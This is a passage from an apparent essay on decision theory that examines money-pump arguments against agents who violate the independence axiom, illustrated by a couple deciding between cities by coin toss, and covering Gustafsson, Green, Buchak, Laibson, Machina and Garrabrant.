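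This scheme works only on couples that look ahead. A myopic couple compares the unlocked toss at 0.510 with the locked one at 0.460 and refuses to pay. If the coin lands on Boston, it takes the free swap, so it ends up in Atlanta with all its money. But by the couple's own ranking before the toss, the couple that pays does better than the myopic one, with 0.460 against 0.332. This is one reason to doubt that the fee is a real loss.

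### The Independence Money Pump

Gustafsson's general scheme, which he calls the Independence Money Pump, works against any agent that prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture with A in place of B. The agent starts with the mixture of B and C, which yields B if some event occurs and C if it doesn't. The scheme then runs as follows.

1. The exploiter offers to let the agent keep its mixture, for a small fee, with no further offers.
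2. If the agent refuses and the event occurs, the exploiter offers to swap B for A.
3. If the agent refuses and the event does not occur, the agent keeps C.

The agent prefers A to B, so it would accept the swap. Refusing the opening offer therefore means choosing the mixture of A and C. The agent prefers the mixture of B and C, even after a small fee, so it pays. In the case of Alice and Bob's coin, A and C are both Atlanta and B is Boston, so the mixture of A and C is Atlanta for certain.

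The California example also fits, with Boston as A, Atlanta as B and California as C. The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta in a straight choice, but prefers Atlanta as its fallback if Bob doesn't get the job. Suppose it already has the plan with Atlanta as the fallback, which scores 0.479, and knows that it will be able to switch to Boston if the job falls through. It would switch, so its plan is worth only 0.429. Because the couple foresees this, it would pay up to about 0.043 each to lock Atlanta in, even though foresight protected it from the earlier California scheme.

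Gustafsson needs six premises to conclude that the preference itself is irrational. Two concern what the agent does when it faces the offers. The first is that an agent who strictly prefers one option to another still prefers it at some small cost, so the agent cannot escape by never paying for anything. Alice and Bob, for example, still prefer the toss to Atlanta at any fee below 0.178. The second is a limited form of backward induction, in which the agent predicts its own choices only at points it can reach without having acted irrationally.

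A third premise is that decision trees are separable. Without it, the couple could turn down the swap because Boston won a fair toss. Gustafsson argues at length that this kind of resoluteness is irrational.

The fourth premise is that an agent that knows the whole set-up must not pay for something it would have had for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Unexploitability. One might object that the free toss was never open to Alice and Bob, because before the coin lands they cannot make their later selves accept Boston. Gustafsson considers this objection for the case of cyclic preferences. He grants that paying is rational for an agent with those preferences, but replies that he is criticising the preferences themselves, since they are the reason the agent cannot secure the free option. Alice and Bob, however, would swap Boston for Atlanta because they both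 have their preferences *and* accept separability, so someone who approves of the toss can blame separability instead.

The fifth premise is that the scheme is possible. Gustafsson notes that this is a substantial assumption, because some outcomes may not be able to occur in the required sequence. If the couple values "Boston, won in a toss that we honoured", an exploiter can't offer to reopen the toss without changing that outcome.

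The last premise extends the argument from one contrived situation to all situations. Preferences that would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible case are irrational in every case. Gustafsson thinks an agent's rationality should not depend on luck, so it makes no difference how rarely anybody meets an exploiter with a lock to sell. He acknowledges the limits of this premise and does not claim that agents with the preferences he recommends will do better in practice, so his argument gives a couple no reason to expect to lose money.

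### Why the couple need not trust itself after a mistake

Critics of backward induction point out that, in its usual form, it requires an agent to predict its choices at every later point, including points it could reach only by acting irrationally. It's not clear why an agent should expect to choose rationally after failing to do so.

Gustafsson illustrates the problem with a version of the contract scheme in which the dean repeats any offer the professor rejects, up to three offers in all. By ordinary backward induction, the professor should accept every offer, and he ends up paying for the contract he started with. But that calculation depends on what he predicts he would do after a mistake. If he expects one mistake to lead to others, the calculation can instead favor refusing the first offer, and then the scheme fails.

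The lock avoids this difficulty because the couple has nothing left to decide once it has paid. Gustafsson calls such problems BI-terminating, meaning that no further choice can follow the one that backward induction prescribes. He can then argue by contradiction. Suppose that Alice and Bob could refuse the lock without being irrational. If the coin then landed on Boston, they would have made no mistake so far, so they would still choose rationally and swap Boston for Atlanta. They can predict this when they decide about the lock, so refusing it means choosing Atlanta at 0.332 over the locked toss at 0.460. That is irrational, which contradicts the supposition, so they must pay. The argument doesn't depend on what the couple would do after an irrational refusal.

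The offers to the professor that begin with the $20 fee have the same structure, and so does a newer scheme in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026), which applies to agents that care whether they know the chances they face. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on a fair coin than on an urn whose contents it does not know. According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, any such agent must at some point expect its preferences to reverse. It prefers X to Y now, but knows that it will find Y at least as good as X whatever it learns next. Anyone who can offer it a switch to Y after it learns more can therefore charge it beforehand for keeping X.

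Alice and Bob's preferences fit this description. Before the toss, they prefer it to Atlanta. If the coin lands heads, they get Atlanta anyway, and if it lands tails, they prefer Atlanta to the outcome they got. The fee is possible because of this reversal, not because of the coin or the interest in fairness, so the scheme is not specific to the geometric score.

### When the two outcomes tie

The lock works on Alice and Bob because they prefer Atlanta to Boston. Diamond's government is indifferent between its two citizens, so after the toss it has no reason to take the good away from the winner.

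At that point, the government's choice depends on how it breaks ties. In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2011) studies agents that choose, in Strotz's phrase, "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". In his theory, an agent that is indifferent between two later choices takes the one that suits its original plan. Such a government would honour the toss and pay nothing for a lock.

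The exploiter can break the tie, for instance by arranging for the good to be slightly damaged if the second citizen wins. The government would now rather give the intact good to the first citizen than a damaged one to the second. If the damage is small enough, the government still prefers the toss to giving the good to the first citizen outright. It then has the same pattern of preferences as Alice and Bob, and it will pay to stop itself from reopening the toss. In the dollar example, the agent that values each of the lotteries F and G at $100 also faces a tie. An exploiter can break it by promising to offer $101 for whichever lottery the toss selects. The agent values the mixture at $110 and foresees selling for $101, so it would pay up to $9 for a lock.

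Breaking the tie requires extra premises. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, identifies which versions of independence need them. Most of his arguments there don't involve an exploiter. They show that an agent with certain preferences must act against one of those preferences whatever it does.

Alice and Bob's case takes the fewest premises. Suppose they get the free toss and a free swap from Boston to Atlanta, with no lock. They have only two plans, to accept Boston or to swap it for Atlanta. Before the toss, the plan to accept scores 0.510 and the plan to swap scores 0.332, so they should not follow the plan to swap. After tails, Atlanta scores more than Boston, so they should not follow the plan to accept either. Gustafsson's central premise is that an agent never follows a plan when it prefers another plan that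 is open to it, either now or at any later point it can reach. Anyone who rejects separability will also reject this premise, because it requires the couple to judge the plans afresh after the coin has landed.

The table shows what the other versions add. "A or C" means a mixture of A and C, and all mixtures in a row use the same probabilities.

| Version of independence | Preferences it rules out | Premises needed |
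|---|---|---|
| Weakest | A over B, but B or C over A or C | Never follow a worse plan; preferences that force a breach of rationality are irrational |
| For constant prospects | A or C over B or C, but B or D over A or D | The above, plus: preferences survive a small cost; a lottery gets worse if every outcome gets worse |
| Strong | Also A over B, but no preference between A or C and B or C | The above, plus: completeness; transitivity; a lottery gets worse if any one outcome gets worse |
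| Strongest | Also no preference between A and B, but A or C over B or C | The same as for the strong version |

Alice and Bob violate the weakest version, so the argument against them can assume very little. The preferences that Diamond gave his government violate the strongest version and the version for constant prospects. The second violation appears when A and D both give the good to the first citizen, B and C both give it to the second, and the chances are even. The government then prefers "A or C", which is a coin toss between the citizens, to "B or C", which gives the good to the second citizen for certain. It also prefers "B or D", which is the same toss, to "A or D", which gives the good to the first citizen for certain.

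An argument from these preferences has to assume that a small cost makes an outcome worse. This assumption is not trivial, because the geometric score gives zero to any allocation in which one citizen gets nothing, whether or not the good is damaged. A government that used the score would remain indifferent, and slight damage would not make it want to reopen the toss. An exploiter could still exploit it by offering a second toss whenever the first citizen wins. The government would accept, leaving the first citizen with only a one in four chance overall, so it would pay beforehand to lock in the fair toss. A government that prefers a fair coin to a lopsided one in this way violates even the weakest version.

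The distinction also matters because expected utility theory needs more than the weakest version. Gustafsson proves this with a deliberately implausible theory that has good, neutral and cancelling outcomes. An agent values a lottery at its probability of a good outcome minus its probability of a cancelling one, or at zero if that difference is negative. The agent satisfies the weakest version along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. It prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but is indifferent between them when each has a half chance of being replaced by a cancelling outcome. It therefore does not maximise expected utility, even though it never strictly prefers a mixture to both its components. So the simplest argument rules out preferences like those of Alice and Bob as a couple, but does not show that every rational agent must maximise expected utility.

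### Paying not to know

A couple that looks ahead may also pay to avoid learning how the coin landed. Suppose a friend has already tossed the coin and sealed the result in an envelope. Alice and Bob can tell the friend to sign a lease for them, in Atlanta if the coin landed on heads and in Boston if it landed on tails. That arrangement scores 0.510. If they learn the result before anybody signs, they will choose Atlanta in either case, which scores 0.332. They would therefore pay up to 0.178 each to keep the envelope shut until the friend has signed. A neighbour who knows the result could charge them for silence by threatening to tell them, without offering a swap.

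An agent that maximises expected utility would not pay the neighbour, because hearing the result would not lead it to a worse choice. Many economists have therefore taken paying as evidence against the preferences behind it. Siniscalchi mentions that Machina, among others, described the refusal of free information as a paradoxical consequence of looking ahead.

Siniscalchi explains it as a trade-off between information and commitment, using an example in which the information is useful. An agent can bet on either of two answers to a question, and a correct bet pays $100 more than a wrong one. Before betting, it can see a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. It does not know how likely each answer is, and it judges every plan by the least favourable probabilities it considers possible. Without the signal, either bet has a worst-case chance of 10 per cent of being correct. If the agent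 could commit to following the signal, that chance would rise to 80 per cent, so the signal would be worth $70 to it.

Without a way to bind itself, the agent bets against the signal after seeing it. In the worst case, following the signal has no chance of winning, while betting against it has a one-in-nine chance. The agent foresees that it will do this and expects to win only 20 per cent of the time, which makes the signal worth just $10. The information is still worth having here, but Siniscalchi points out that the commitment problem can be so severe that an agent would rationally pay to avoid information.

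Alice and Bob are in that position. The coin tells them nothing about which city is better, so learning the result has no benefit to offset the damage to their plan. For the same reason, they would pay to have the option of a free swap removed. They value the toss at 0.332 with the swap and 0.510 without it.

Bradley and Stefánsson accept that people who care about fair chances will behave in this way. Someone who wants to use a coin to divide a good fairly should avoid learning how it landed until she has settled who gets the good on heads and who gets it on tails, because otherwise she is just choosing a winner. They agree with Siniscalchi that "information aversion" is a misleading name for this, since such a person avoids information only where it would defeat her purpose. They argue that if it is reasonable to value fair chances, it is also reasonable to protect them, and that citing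 the avoidance of information as evidence against the preference begs the question.

This is a good reply to anyone who finds the behaviour odd in itself, but it does not deal with the neighbour's fee. On Bradley and Stefánsson's view, the neighbour has little time to charge it, because the couple needs to remain ignorant only until it has settled what heads and tails will mean. Bradley and Stefánsson think that someone who values the fair chance will then stand by the result, so she needs neither a lock nor a signed lease.

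### Are agents that look ahead immune to money pumps?

In 2026, users of the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether foresight protects an agent that violates independence. The argument started with the post *On The Independence Axiom*, which responded to Peter Hammond. He had shown in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and accepts separability. The post argued that independence is not the only protection against money pumps, and claimed that resolute and sophisticated agents are both immune. It said sophisticated agents are immune because they never make a plan that they later abandon.

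The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that, on the usual definition, it counts as a money pump if an agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free, and that sophisticated agents that violate independence sometimes do this. The author agreed and added a correction to the post, which now claimed that nobody can lead a sophisticated agent to a loss it did not foresee through a series of trades that it welcomes at each step. Such an agent may still choose a plan that is worse than another available at the start.

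Alice and Bob's lock shows how both sides could be right. The couple accepts a single trade, gets the protection it paid for, and never trades back. They haven't been pumped if a money pump must take its victim round a circle of trades, but they have each been pumped out of 0.05 if it is enough that they paid for a result they could have had for free. The disagreement depends on what "could" means. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent is able to follow it intentionally, and Alice and Bob are able to refuse the lock and then refuse the swap, although they know they won't.

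Armstrong said that an agent that sees a weak money pump coming can behave as if it satisfied independence. That is true when the exploiter sells only a toss and a way back, since the couple then stays in Atlanta, but it is false when he sells a lock. The couple then pays 0.05 for a toss between Atlanta and Boston when it could have had Atlanta for free, which no agent that preferred Atlanta and satisfied independence would do.

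Gustafsson's definition suits his purpose of testing whether preferences are rational. The circle of trades matters more for working out how much money a couple might lose, because an exploiter who can take them through it repeatedly can collect each time. With a lock, he collects once per toss, and never more than the toss is worth to the couple. After the correction, the post's author concluded that sophisticated agents are exploitable in a way that resolute agents are not, and continued to defend resolute choice against Gustafsson's objections.

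## What the exploiter must know and control

Every scheme so far has relied on an exploiter who knows how Alice and Bob rank their options, can make them an offer at any time, and can find them a home in Atlanta after the coin has landed on Boston. Green specified what such an exploiter can do and worked out which agents are vulnerable to him.

### Green's model

The agent in Green's model holds a lottery over amounts of money, which may pay one amount for certain. It ranks lotteries only by the probability they give to each amount, and it always prefers more money to less. A small change in a lottery changes its value to the agent only a little. Every lottery therefore has a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the agent values equally.

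The outsider knows the agent's preferences and can make a risk play out in steps that the agent observes. Between steps, he can offer to exchange whatever the agent still stands to receive for something it likes at least as much, and the agent accepts every such offer. The outsider provides whatever the agent ends up with and keeps what it traded away.

The exploiter succeeds if the agent's original claim stochastically dominates the one it ends up with. This means that for every sum of money, the original claim gave at least as good a chance of receiving that much or more, and for some sum it gave a better chance. Anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer the dominating claim, whatever their attitude to risk, so the agent cannot defend the loss as a matter of taste.

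The table shows when Green's outsider can succeed.

| Agent's preferences | Starting from a sure sum | Starting from random wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy independence | Never | Never |
| Violate independence but are quasi-convex | Never | From some starting points |
| Include a preference for mixtures | From some starting points | From some starting points |

An agent that satisfies independence is safe from these money pumps because improving one branch of a lottery always improves the whole lottery. Each exchange it accepts therefore leaves it at least as well off by its initial preferences, so it cannot end up with a dominated claim, which it would rank below the one it started with.

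Green uses what Armstrong calls a weak money pump against an agent that violates independence. He finds three lotteries, F, G and H, such that the agent is indifferent between F and G but prefers a mixture of G and H to the same mixture of F and H. The agent starts with the mixture of F and H and pays a small fee to replace F with G. If the draw selects G, the agent accepts F and part of the fee in exchange for G.

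When the agent starts with a sure sum, the outsider has to create the risk. Suppose the agent's preferences are quasi-convex, so that it never values a mixture above the better of the options in it. Whenever the agent accepts a lottery, at least one branch must then be at least as good as what it gave up. If we follow such a branch at every step, we reach a payment that the agent likes at least as much as its original sum, so the outsider cannot guarantee that the agent ends up with less money.

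An agent that prefers mixtures violates quasi-convexity, so there is some sure sum from which it can be exploited. Green's proof uses the scheme that took an agent from $105 to $101, but the agent in the proof starts with the mixture's exact certainty equivalent and is indifferent to each trade.

Green concludes that the threat of exploitation is a strong argument for quasi-convexity but only a qualified one for independence. An agent that violates independence but is quasi-convex loses only if it holds the wrong kind of random wealth, and someone would have to show that people actually hold it. This conclusion depends on how the agent chooses from step to step. Dekel and colleagues compare it with results that rest on other assumptions. Machina's approach allows any preferences, Gul and Lantto's requires betweenness, and Hammond's allows only expected utility.

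### An agent that dislikes tossing a coin

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory illustrates the middle row of the table. Under this theory, an agent values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. Expected utility theory is the special case in which r(p) = p. A cautious agent has a convex r, such as r(p) = p², which gives possible improvements less weight.

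*Risk-taking and tie-breaking* (Doody 2023) considers an agent called Reu, who uses this function and values each extra dollar equally. She can bet for or against a horse that has a one-in-four chance of winning.

| Bet | Horse wins | Horse loses | Value to Reu |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | $4 | $2 | 2 + (1/4)² × 2 = $2.125 |
| Against | $1 | $3 | 1 + (3/4)² × 2 = $2.125 |

Since she is indifferent, she might toss a coin to decide. But the toss gives her a 7 in 8 chance of at least $2, an even chance of at least $3 and a 1 in 8 chance of $4, so she values it at

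1 + (7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)² = $2.031

She would pay up to nine cents to avoid the toss. Doody points out that the toss has the same mean and variance as each bet, so neither standard measure explains why she should like it less.

Because r is convex, the value of a mixture never exceeds the average value of its parts. Reu's preferences are therefore quasi-convex, and an outsider cannot pump her if she starts with cash. But he can if she already has the toss, which gives her the bet against the horse on heads and the bet for it on tails. He offers to replace the bet against with $2.125 in cash. The toss would then be worth $2.078 to her, so she pays him four cents for the swap. If the coin lands on heads, he gives her the original bet for the $2.125 and returns one cent. She ends up with the bet she would have had anyway, but has lost three cents on heads or four on tails.

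The outsider can guarantee his profit only if he sees how Reu's own coin and race turn out. If he can't, he must take over her claim and pay her according to another coin and race with the same odds. She still ends up with a dominated claim, and he gains 3.5 cents on average. But he could lose $2.96 if her claim pays $1 and he owes her $3.96. Green notes that such a trade still makes sense for an outsider who does not mind risk or who deals with many agents.

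A risk-seeking agent has the opposite problem. With r(p) = 2p − p², which gives improvements extra weight, it values each bet at $2.875 and the toss at $2.969. The outsider can sell it the toss for $2.96, then buy back whichever bet the coin selects for $2.88. This agent prefers the mixture for reasons unrelated to fairness, and it loses eight cents from a sure starting sum.

Reu's dislike of mixtures can also cost her money without an exploiter. In Doody's main example, one door leads to a choice between the two bets and $2.125 in cash, and another door leads to $2.0625 in cash. Reu prefers every prize behind the first door to the one behind the second. But if she expects to pick at random among prizes she likes equally, she values the first door at only $2, so she takes the second. If she expects to choose by comparing the prizes in pairs, she may value the first door more highly. Doody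 objects that the way Reu breaks a tie shouldn't matter so much.

### Knowing the agent's prices

An exploiter who sells a coin toss needs to know what the agent would accept for each possible result, because an agent may buy the toss without preferring it to both outcomes. For example, an ordinary expected utility maximiser that values F at $112 and G at $106 values an even mixture at $109, so it will pay $105 for the mixture. But it will not sell F or G for $101, so the exploiter is left owing a lottery that he sold for too little.

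With Alice and Bob, the exploiter has to price the second trade correctly. The couple values Atlanta at 0.02 per person more than Boston. If the exploiter charges 0.02 for the toss and then asks 0.03 to switch a Boston result to Atlanta, the couple keeps Boston, because it values Atlanta at 0.247 after the charges and Boston at 0.265. It has paid 0.02 for a toss it wanted and received the result.

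The exploiter must also know what the couple starts with, because he would need a different series of offers for a couple that already has Boston. And he must know that they like randomising, because people who dislike it will not buy even the first toss.

### What the agent knows about the exploiter

*Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the exploiter know no more than the agent. This rule only concerns what the agent's loss proves, so a swindler who just wants the money has good reason to break it.

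Alice and Bob's foresight protects them from the toss seller only if they are almost certain that he will come back. Suppose they look ahead and think there is a probability q that, after a Boston result, he will offer Atlanta for another 0.01. They know they would accept. If they buy the toss for 0.02, their expected utilities are

Alice: 0.490 + 0.405q

Bob: 0.490 − 0.395q

The geometric mean of these numbers stays above 0.332, the score for keeping Atlanta, until q reaches about 0.92. So the couple buys the toss even if it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a second offer. An exploiter who already knows that he will return can exploit a couple that reasons correctly from the information it has.

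Uncertainty has the opposite effect on an exploiter who sells a lock. The couple pays him because it expects a free swap from Boston to Atlanta to be available. At a fee of 0.05, the locked toss scores 0.460, and the unlocked toss scores less than that only if the chance of a swap is above about 58 per cent. A couple that has never heard of the swap, or thinks the exploiter is probably bluffing, won't pay.

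Being believed matters most when a scheme has many steps. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes one that takes more than a million dollars from an agent with cyclic preferences who looks ahead. The exploiter announces a series of about a hundred million offers, each priced a cent below the last. The agent foresees where refusing would lead and accepts the first and most expensive offer. The agent has to believe that the exploiter would make the remaining offers, though he never has to make them.

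### Between the toss and the lease

The exploiter must make his second offer after the coin has landed and before the couple has done anything irrevocable. While the coin is in the air, the couple prefers the toss to Atlanta and will not trade the toss for it. After the couple has signed a lease, he has nothing to sell them unless he can also get them out of it.

Dekel and colleagues treat this interval as a separate stage of a decision. The agent first chooses the odds. At the interim stage, it has seen what its coin selected and decides whether to follow through. They argue that reconsidering matters only when the agent must finally act. If a friend signs the lease as soon as the coin lands, the agent never reaches that moment, and the exploiter collects only the fee for the toss.

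Green's outsider also needs an agent that doesn't care whether a lottery plays out in one step or two. Dekel and colleagues study agents that do care. These agents value a toss between lotteries by first replacing each lottery with its certainty equivalent. If such an agent has $105 in cash and values F and G at $100 each, it treats a toss between them as a sure $100 and refuses to pay more than that. It might pay up to $110 for the same overall odds in a single draw. But a single draw has no point at which the exploiter could buy back F or G, so he cannot use the higher price.

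### Undoing the result

The exploiter must also be able to deliver what he offers. To bring Alice and Bob back from Boston, he needs a home in Atlanta that stays available until the coin lands. Keeping it empty may cost him more than he earns, which is 0.02 or 0.03 from each of them. He still needs the home if he sells them another toss instead, because that toss could also send them to Atlanta. Likewise, once a child has eaten the treat, nobody can sell the mother a second toss for it.

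The $105 scheme avoids this problem, because there the exploiter only has to cancel his own debt.

The exploiter can reduce the cost in Alice and Bob's case by using a weighted coin, and he does not have to hide the weighting from them. Suppose he charges 0.02 for a coin that lands on Atlanta nine times in ten. Alice's expected utility is then 0.818 and Bob's is 0.178, which gives a score of 0.382. Keeping Atlanta scores 0.332, so the couple pays. They end up in Boston only one time in ten, so he rarely has to arrange the move back.

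### The agent's own lock

An agent that can bind itself cheaply will not pay much for the exploiter's lock. Suppose Alice and Bob can sign a binding agreement to honour the toss at a cost of 0.01 each. The exploiter can then charge at most 0.01 for his lock, however much the toss is worth to them. The agreement also helps them against the toss seller. They can pay 0.02 for the toss and 0.01 to bind themselves, then ignore his offer to move them back, which leaves them with a score of 0.480.

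Such agreements are harder to write than they seem. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, discusses them for people who plan to save but later prefer to spend. These people have to foresee their change of mind, and the contract may have to cover many contingencies. Irreversible contracts are also risky for anyone who might be making a mistake. The contract works only if no third party can undo it.

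Alice and Bob could run into the last problem. Suppose they promise to pay a neighbour 0.05 each if they reopen the choice. If the coin lands on Boston, moving to Atlanta is worth only 0.02 to each of them, so they will not pay the full penalty. But the neighbour gets nothing if they stay in Boston, so she and the couple all gain if she releases them from the promise for 0.01 each. The agreement therefore lets her collect the exploiter's fee. It would bind the couple only if it involved someone who would not renegotiate, even when everyone present wanted to.

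### Competition between exploiters

Laibson gives an example of how competition protects people from their own mistakes. Someone who believes an apple will save their life may value one at $10 million, but still pays the ordinary price at any market stall. But if they believe only one farm's apples will do, and the farmer knows it, he can charge them a fortune.

The same protection can defeat money pumps. Laibson describes a consumer called Naif, who has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. He always gives the present twice the weight of any later day, but wrongly expects that tomorrow he will weigh the remaining two days equally. The table shows what he has for each day after two trades in each of two cases, one with a single trader who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers and the other with many competing traders.

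| Stage | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader leaves Naif with less on every day. The competing traders offer him better prices, so he can trade back to where he began when he changes his mind. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves more generally that in a competitive market in equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, even if they are wrong about their own future behaviour.

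Their theorem assumes time-separable preferences, meaning that a plan's value is the sum of separate values for each period. It does not directly cover Alice and Bob, whose geometric score violates independence. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces time separability with another condition that protects consumers in a market, but it too deals with tastes that change over time.

Still, competition helps the couple for the same reason it helps Naif. Tossing a coin costs almost nothing, so if one exploiter charges 0.02, another can charge 0.01, and so on until the fee nearly disappears. The fee for undoing a Boston result would likewise fall to the cost of arranging the move. A myopic couple would still pay that cost, because no seller can stay in business charging less. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of their paper, found that once trading has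 costs, pumps are plausible only against agents with mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour.

Competition can also do harm. In Laibson's example, an agent who predicts her own choices receives 2.5 units today, 2 tomorrow and 1.5 the day after. She knows that tomorrow she will borrow from the last day, so she consumes more today and ends up consuming 3, 2 and 1. By her own preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off without a market. Alice and Bob have the same problem if many people will move them from Boston to Atlanta for free. They lose no money, but the toss becomes worth no more to them than Atlanta. Competition between sellers of locks would help, as long as a lock kept out every seller of swaps.

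The agent may also be able to respond strategically. *Dutch Books and Conditional Probability* (Border and Segal, 1994) considers an oddsmaker who does not revise his odds as the rules of conditional probability require, so bettors can guarantee themselves a profit at his expense. But if he chooses his odds as a move in a game against the bettors, his odds in equilibrium need not follow those rules. Breaking the rules may therefore be sensible when opponents react, even though it looks like a mistake against a fixed series of bets.

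### A player facing a predictor

In some games, a player wants to randomise because an opponent can predict any deliberate choice. Suppose the player chooses between moves a and b, and the opponent chooses between c and d. The opponent wants to minimise the player's payoff and can predict everything about the player except how a fair coin will land. The table gives the player's payoffs.

| Player's move | Opponent plays c | Opponent plays d |
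|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 1 |

If the player settles on a, the predictor answers with c and the player gets 0. If the player settles on b, the predictor answers with d and the player gets 1. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives the player an average of 2 against c and 2.5 against d, so the player prefers the toss to either move.

An exploiter might try the usual scheme. The player intends to play b, and the exploiter charges 0.1 to toss a coin and switch the move to a if it lands on heads. The player accepts, because the toss is worth 1.9 after the fee and playing b is worth 1. If the coin lands on heads, the exploiter offers to switch the move back to b for another 0.1. He expects the player to accept, since a was worth 0 and b was worth 1.

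But a was worth 0 only because the predictor would have predicted it, and the predictor does not know how the coin landed. It can still predict how the player will respond to the second offer. A player who would accept ends up playing b whichever way the coin lands. The predictor foresees this and answers with d, so the player gets 1, less 0.1 or 0.2 in fees. A player who would decline gets an average of 1.9, so declining is the better policy.

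With a fair coin, the player needs some discipline to follow this policy. The predictor's best answer is c, which pays the player 4 for b and nothing for a. If the coin selects a, the player would want to switch to b, but the predictor would have foreseen the switch. The player can do better by choosing a with probability 3/7, which gives an average payoff of 16/7, or about 2.29, whatever the predictor does. The predictor can hold the player to that average by choosing c with probability 3/7. Both moves are then worth 16/7 to the player even after the coin has landed, so the player has no reason to pay for a switch. Dekel and colleagues require that, in any equilibrium where players cannot commit to their odds, each player be willing to make whichever move the coin selects.

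The exploiter could restore the player's incentive to trade by telling the predictor how the coin landed. After heads, a would be worth 0 again, and the player would pay up to 1 to return to b. This works only if the player doesn't expect the leak, because a player who did would value the toss at only 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, and would not buy it.

The player can satisfy the independence axiom throughout, because the same move leads to different payoffs depending on what the predictor knows. But keeping a coin secret would not protect Alice and Bob, because Atlanta is worth 0.92 to Alice and 0.12 to Bob whether or not anybody predicted it. After a Boston result, they would still pay to move to Atlanta.

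## Whether the agent can reasonably refuse to reopen the choice

If the coin lands on Boston and the exploiter offers to swap it for Atlanta, Alice and Bob can refuse, and then none of his schemes works. He keeps the 0.02 they paid for the toss, but they wanted the toss and got its result. He can't sell them a lock either, because they don't need one if they will turn down the swap. They agree to the swap only if they accept separability, and so compare Boston with Atlanta as they would have without the coin.

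An example of Howard Raiffa's, which Lotito sets out, shows why separability is an appealing principle. Someone will draw a ball at nine o'clock from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins some prize. After a white ball, the person chooses at five past nine between $1 million for sure and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. It is natural to think that this choice should not depend on the prize for an orange ball, and that the person would choose the same way if they had to announce the choice before the draw, at five to nine. Someone who always gives both of these answers satisfies independence.

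A couple with Alice and Bob's preferences must either want one thing before the draw and another after it, or let what they do depend on what might have happened. They do the first if they are myopic. If they refuse to trade, what they do when Bob doesn't get the job in California depends on the fact that he might have got it.

### A risk already borne

Machina thought that agents who violate independence should answer yes to the first question. As Gul and Lantto report his view, separability is a version of independence for choices made over time, so citing it against someone who rejects independence begs the question. He also thought that a risk that has passed may still be relevant because the agent has "consumed" it. Just as someone who has eaten doesn't order as if they were still hungry, someone who has just run a risk may want something different from someone who has not.

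Lotito explains how an agent can choose this way. At each decision, the agent puts the closed branches back, with their original probabilities, and ranks the complete lotteries by its original preferences. After tails, Alice and Bob therefore compare "Atlanta on heads, Boston on tails" with "Atlanta on heads, Atlanta on tails". The table applies the rule to a free first toss followed by free offers, and assumes that Alice and Bob would have kept the result if the coin had landed the other way.

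| Offer | Accept, looking only ahead | Refuse, looking only ahead | Accept, counting the whole toss | Refuse, counting the whole toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, after tails | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.510 |
| A new toss, after tails | 0.510 | 0.300 | 0.475 | 0.510 |
| A new toss, after heads | 0.510 | 0.332 | 0.464 | 0.510 |

The couple accepts every offer if they consider only what can still happen, but they refuse every offer, even though all of them are free, if they consider the whole toss. They can apply this second rule even to offers they didn't foresee.

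Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, regard fair procedures as a convincing application of Machina's idea. In their example, a random device awards a pie to a woman or to another player, with equal chances. She can accept the award or leave both of them with nothing. If the other player wins and she cares only about equal outcomes, she should reject the award, since leaving both with nothing is more equal than giving one of them a pie. But she may accept it because she had the same chance of winning. Trautmann and Wakker conclude that anyone who cares about procedures in this way must give up either separability or the habit of carrying out their plans.

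Machina's rule protects any preference for mixtures, whatever its source, including that of the risk-seeking agent who preferred a coin toss between two bets on a horse to either bet. But the rule does not explain why a past risk *should* matter. Someone who has run a risk and lost has the same money and options as someone who never ran it. To persuade a person who sees no difference between the two, the agent needs a further reason.

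### Turning down the penny

Garrabrant offers such a reason to explain why, in the California case, the couple would not pay a penny for Boston after Bob fails to get the job. He says they don't want Boston and are happy to move to Atlanta. In most of the possibilities they considered, Bob was in California and very well off, so he can accept a loss in this one.

The scores support his view. The plan with Atlanta as the fallback scores 0.479 and the plan with Boston scores 0.429, so a couple that evaluates the whole prospect would refuse to switch to Boston even if switching were free. Garrabrant calls such a couple updateless. After learning that they can't go to California, they still take into account that they had a chance of going. Their concern for fairness is "non-local", meaning that it depends partly on what happens in other possible worlds.

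But the actual Bob doesn't live in those worlds. He has lost the job, he is about to move to a city he values at 0.10, and he would much prefer Boston. Garrabrant answers that the agent is the couple, not Bob, and that the couple has its own preferences. This shows that the couple is consistent, but it's less clear that it gives Bob a reason to go along with the couple's choice. If the couple had tossed a coin to be fair to both of them and Bob had lost, Alice could remind him that he had agreed to the toss and might have won. Here an employer created the chance, for reasons unrelated to Alice. She can still point out that they agreed on Atlanta while the job was open, and that Bob might have refused if his prospects had been worse.

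### The benefit of a fair chance

Bradley and Stefánsson try to show that keeping to the coin's result is still the best choice after the coin has landed. They return to the example of the decision-maker who can either give an intact good to one person, R, or toss a coin to decide which of two others, B and G, gets a slightly damaged one.

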